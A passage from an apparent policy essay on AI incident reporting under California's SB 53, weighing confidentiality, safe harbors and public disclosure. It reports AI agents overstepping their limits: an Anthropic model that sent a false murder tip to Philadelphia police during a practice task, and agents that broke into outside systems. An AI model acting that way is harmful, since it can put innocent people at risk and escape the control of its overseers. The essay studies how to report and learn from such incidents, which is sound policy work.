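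Safe harbors might also make developers less careful in testing, if they could escape a fine by reporting any failure. The designers of a trial could withhold protection from deliberate violations, as the FAA does, and from repeated failures with the same cause. They would also have to specify which penalties were waived, since a state's promise not to fine a developer wouldn't stop a victim from suing.

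### When an incident has a victim

Gabriel Accascina suggested that AI incident reports stay confidential and that the lessons from them become public. The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police is a good test of this rule if we change one fact.

Suppose the tip had not gone to spam, and detectives had read it in July and arrested a man who matched the description. Anthropic would have discovered the tip on September 28 and, following the rule, sent a confidential report to a receiving body. The body would have advised other developers to block agents from submitting forms on live websites during practice tasks. The man would have stayed in jail, because neither the police nor his lawyer would have known that the witness was a language model.

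De-identification makes this worse, because a bulletin vague enough to hide Anthropic's identity would also be too vague for the man's lawyer to recognize the case. Mentioning a false murder tip in Philadelphia would identify everyone involved.

The rule can be kept if it protects only the explanation of a failure, not the fact that it happened. The police and the man's lawyer should learn at once that the tip was false, which company's model sent it and when. In the real case, Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip. The delay did little harm because the message was sitting in a spam folder, but in this version it would have kept the man in jail for nine more days.

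The receiving body, by contrast, needs a candid account of why nobody had thought to forbid the model from submitting forms, and whether anyone had raised the problem before. That account can stay confidential. The public should get a factual report that names the company and describes what it changed, published after a delay if the police need one to protect their investigation. If the man sued, he could demand the logs, and privilege could protect only the company's analysis.

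Under this approach, two identical mistakes can be treated differently because of luck. A mistaken tip becomes public if it reaches a detective but might stay confidential if it lands in spam. David Marx objected to the same problem when hospitals punished nurses according to how much harm their errors did. However, telling a victim what happened is not a punishment. The careless engineer deserves the same response in both cases, but only a man jailed because of the tip needs the facts to get out.

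A harder objection is that companies might stop looking for incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid the deadline by not searching its logs. Anthropic found its January break-in only because it reviewed old records in August, and requiring disclosure of every such discovery could discourage further searches. Regulators could require developers to monitor their agents and check old records, and treat failure to do so as a more serious offense than reporting late.

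Voters need less detail than victims, but they need enough to judge whether the companies and their regulators are doing their jobs. SB 53 is supposed to help them do that. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and concludes that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's yearly summaries begin in 2027, but the first could list no incidents for a year in which agents from several companies broke into outside systems, because no AI break-in so far has clearly met the reporting threshold.

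Lowering the threshold would fix the empty summary, but the state would then have to decide what to publish. Ranking developers by the number of near misses they report would make the most candid developer look the most dangerous, just as the nursing units that discussed mistakes openly had the highest error counts. The state could instead name companies when an incident affects an outsider, and publish near misses by cause. Voters would then learn, for example, that 14 tests had run with an open internet connection, but not which company had reported the most near misses.
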